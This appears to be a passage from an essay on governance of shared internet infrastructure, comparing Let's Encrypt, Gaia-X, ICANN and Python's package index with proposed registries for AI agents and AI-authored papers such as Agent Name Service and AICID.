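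The charity doesn't charge its users, so serving twice as many websites means more work without more income. According to ISRG's *Annual Reports* page, all its funding comes from donations by people and organisations. Its sponsors have included Google, Mozilla and Amazon, and Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency recently gave €1 million towards certificates that can withstand attacks from quantum computers.

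The companies that make browsers have more direct power over Let's Encrypt. Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla each keep a list of the certificate issuers that their software trusts. If Google removed Let's Encrypt from Chrome's list, hundreds of millions of websites would need another issuer. Google announced in 2024 that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a long-established commercial issuer that had repeatedly broken the rules. Entrust sold that part of its business within months.

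This supervision has clear benefits. In 2020 Let's Encrypt discovered that a programming error had affected about three million certificates, and industry rules gave it five days to cancel them. It cancelled about 1.7 million and left most of the rest in place to avoid breaking websites that still used them. It had to publicly explain its actions to people who could have ended its business. An AI developer whose model breaks a safety rule rarely has to answer to anyone with that power.

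But the supervisors have commercial interests of their own. Google sponsors Let's Encrypt, competes with it and decides whether Chrome will accept its certificates. Apple has also overruled certificate issuers. They voted down a proposal for shorter certificate lifetimes in 2019, and a few months later Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates lasting more than about 13 months. The issuers had to comply. The change was good for security, but Apple could just as easily have imposed a bad one.

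### Gaia-X and the companies it hoped to replace

Gaia-X chose to admit powerful companies as members, whereas Let's Encrypt has to deal with them because they own the browsers. Germany and France launched Gaia-X in 2020, as European companies and governments were becoming heavily dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google to store their data. Some politicians talked about a European rival to these companies, but Gaia-X became an association in Brussels that writes specifications and awards labels, so that customers can check where a service keeps their data and move it elsewhere.

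Amazon, Microsoft and Google joined Gaia-X within months, as did the Chinese companies Alibaba and Huawei. Only companies headquartered in Europe could sit on the board, but foreign members could join the working groups that drafted the specifications. Scaleway, a French cloud company and one of the 22 founding members, announced in November 2021 that it would leave. Its chief executive argued that the association was reinforcing the dominance it was supposed to challenge. Microsoft, Amazon, Huawei and Alibaba were among the sponsors of that month's Gaia-X summit.

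Defenders of Gaia-X replied that most European customers already used American clouds, and that a customer can't easily move its data out of Amazon's cloud unless Amazon supports the transfer method. A standard that only small European companies followed would have helped very few people. Gaia-X also reserved its highest label for providers with European headquarters, so American companies could help write the rules without qualifying for that label.

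European providers' share of the European cloud market fell from 29 percent in 2017 to about 15 percent in 2022, according to the research firm Synergy, and was still about 15 percent in 2025. Gaia-X is not much to blame, since a label does little to help providers compete with companies that spend tens of billions of dollars a year on data centres. Governments could have made the label matter by requiring it when they bought cloud services, but France relies mainly on its own certificate for sensitive public data.

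Excluding foreign companies from Gaia-X's board probably mattered less than either side thought, because much of the influence belongs to whoever can spare engineers to write the first draft, as in the AAIF's working groups. Excluding those companies from the working groups as well would have made Gaia-X more independent, but it would also have given them even less reason to follow its specifications.

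### What AI projects could copy

ICANN could block the .org sale because it controlled a list that everyone needed, refusing didn't reduce its income, and a state official could have taken it to court if it had agreed. MCP has none of these advantages, because anyone can use the specification without permission, nobody pays for each connection, and Oregon's attorney general can't sue on the Linux Foundation's behalf.

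An official registry could give a protocol's owner more control. MCP's maintainers opened one for tools in September 2025, but they designed it to let others copy the data and build their own lists. This protects users if the official registry starts favoring particular companies, but removing a dangerous tool from the official list won't remove it from the others.

Programmers find it harder to avoid the Python Package Index, because Python's standard installation tool uses it by default. The Python Software Foundation (PSF) can delete malicious packages from it, which gives a non-profit power over what AI developers install. The PSF could also charge for heavy use. In September 2025 the PSF and the operators of several other registries called for commercial users to pay a fairer share of the costs. Companies can legally keep their own copies of open-source packages, so the PSF couldn't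 charge much, but even modest fees would make it less dependent on gifts from companies such as Anthropic.

Names are more promising because two agents can't safely share one. If two programs claim to act for a customer's bank, other programs need a way to tell which is genuine. On 10 November 2026 the Linux Foundation took on Agent Name Service (ANS), a project to provide one, with support from 11 organisations. A company registers its agent under a domain it already owns and publishes the agent's identity through the domain name system. Another agent can then check that identity before sending money, much as a browser checks a website. A public log helps people detect unauthorised changes.

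ANS uses the existing ICANN instead of building a new one, so the committee that runs the project mainly decides how the specification should work and has little power over any particular agent. The company that sold an agent's domain can suspend the domain for fraud, and the issuer of the agent's certificate can revoke the certificate. A verified name doesn't mean that an agent is safe, since criminals can also buy domains and get certificates for them.

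ANS would become a chokepoint only if the services that agents need turned away agents without a verified name. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could do this through ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They would then have the same power over agent names that browser makers have over certificates, and all three already have guaranteed seats on the AAIF's board. Banks and payment companies would be better enforcers because they lose money to fraud, and many of them buy AI without selling it.

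Charging for names could also reduce a foundation's dependence on its members. Registries pay ICANN roughly 25 cents a year for each name. At that rate, fees for ten million agents would bring in $2.5 million a year, nearly as much as the AAIF's eight Platinum members pay in dues. But a body that earns money from every name has a reason to register as many as possible with little scrutiny. And under the current design, most of the money would go to companies that sell domains, such as GoDaddy, which was promoting ANS in 2025.

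A smaller proposal would have more independent enforcers. *AICID* (Vidal and Monperrus, 2026) proposes identifiers for AI systems that write scientific papers. Each record would name the underlying model and a responsible person, who would have to prove their identity through ORCID, a non-profit that has issued more than 25 million identifiers to human researchers. Journals could enforce the scheme by refusing papers from AI systems without an AICID, and most journal publishers don't build the leading models.

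Only an early prototype of AICID exists. Vidal and Monperrus want a non-profit to run it, with publishers, universities, AI developers and others on the board. Institutions would pay annual membership fees, as they do for ORCID, so AI companies wouldn't need to be the main funders. Anyone would be free to copy the registry's software and data, so a rival could take over if the non-profit behaved badly, provided that publishers agreed to switch.

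The obvious way to get round AICID is to submit an AI system's paper under a human name. The proposal relies on people registering their AI systems honestly, and a publisher that can't recognise AI writing won't know which papers are missing an identifier. The proposal also lets the person responsible for a system decide whether a new version of its model needs a new AICID. Someone whose system had produced fraudulent papers could therefore register a new version and get a clean record, although both records would still lead to the same person.

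Vidal and Monperrus propose that the non-profit settle disputes over identifiers itself, and don't propose an outside body that could overrule it. One remedy would be to set up the non-profit as a charity in a state whose attorney general can enforce its purpose. ANS could have a similar arrangement if it needs a central registry. The charity would own the list and hire a separate operator, which couldn't sell the business or change its purpose without the charity's consent. An operator would accept that condition much more readily now, while agent names are worth very little, than after an investor had offered a billion dollars for the registry.
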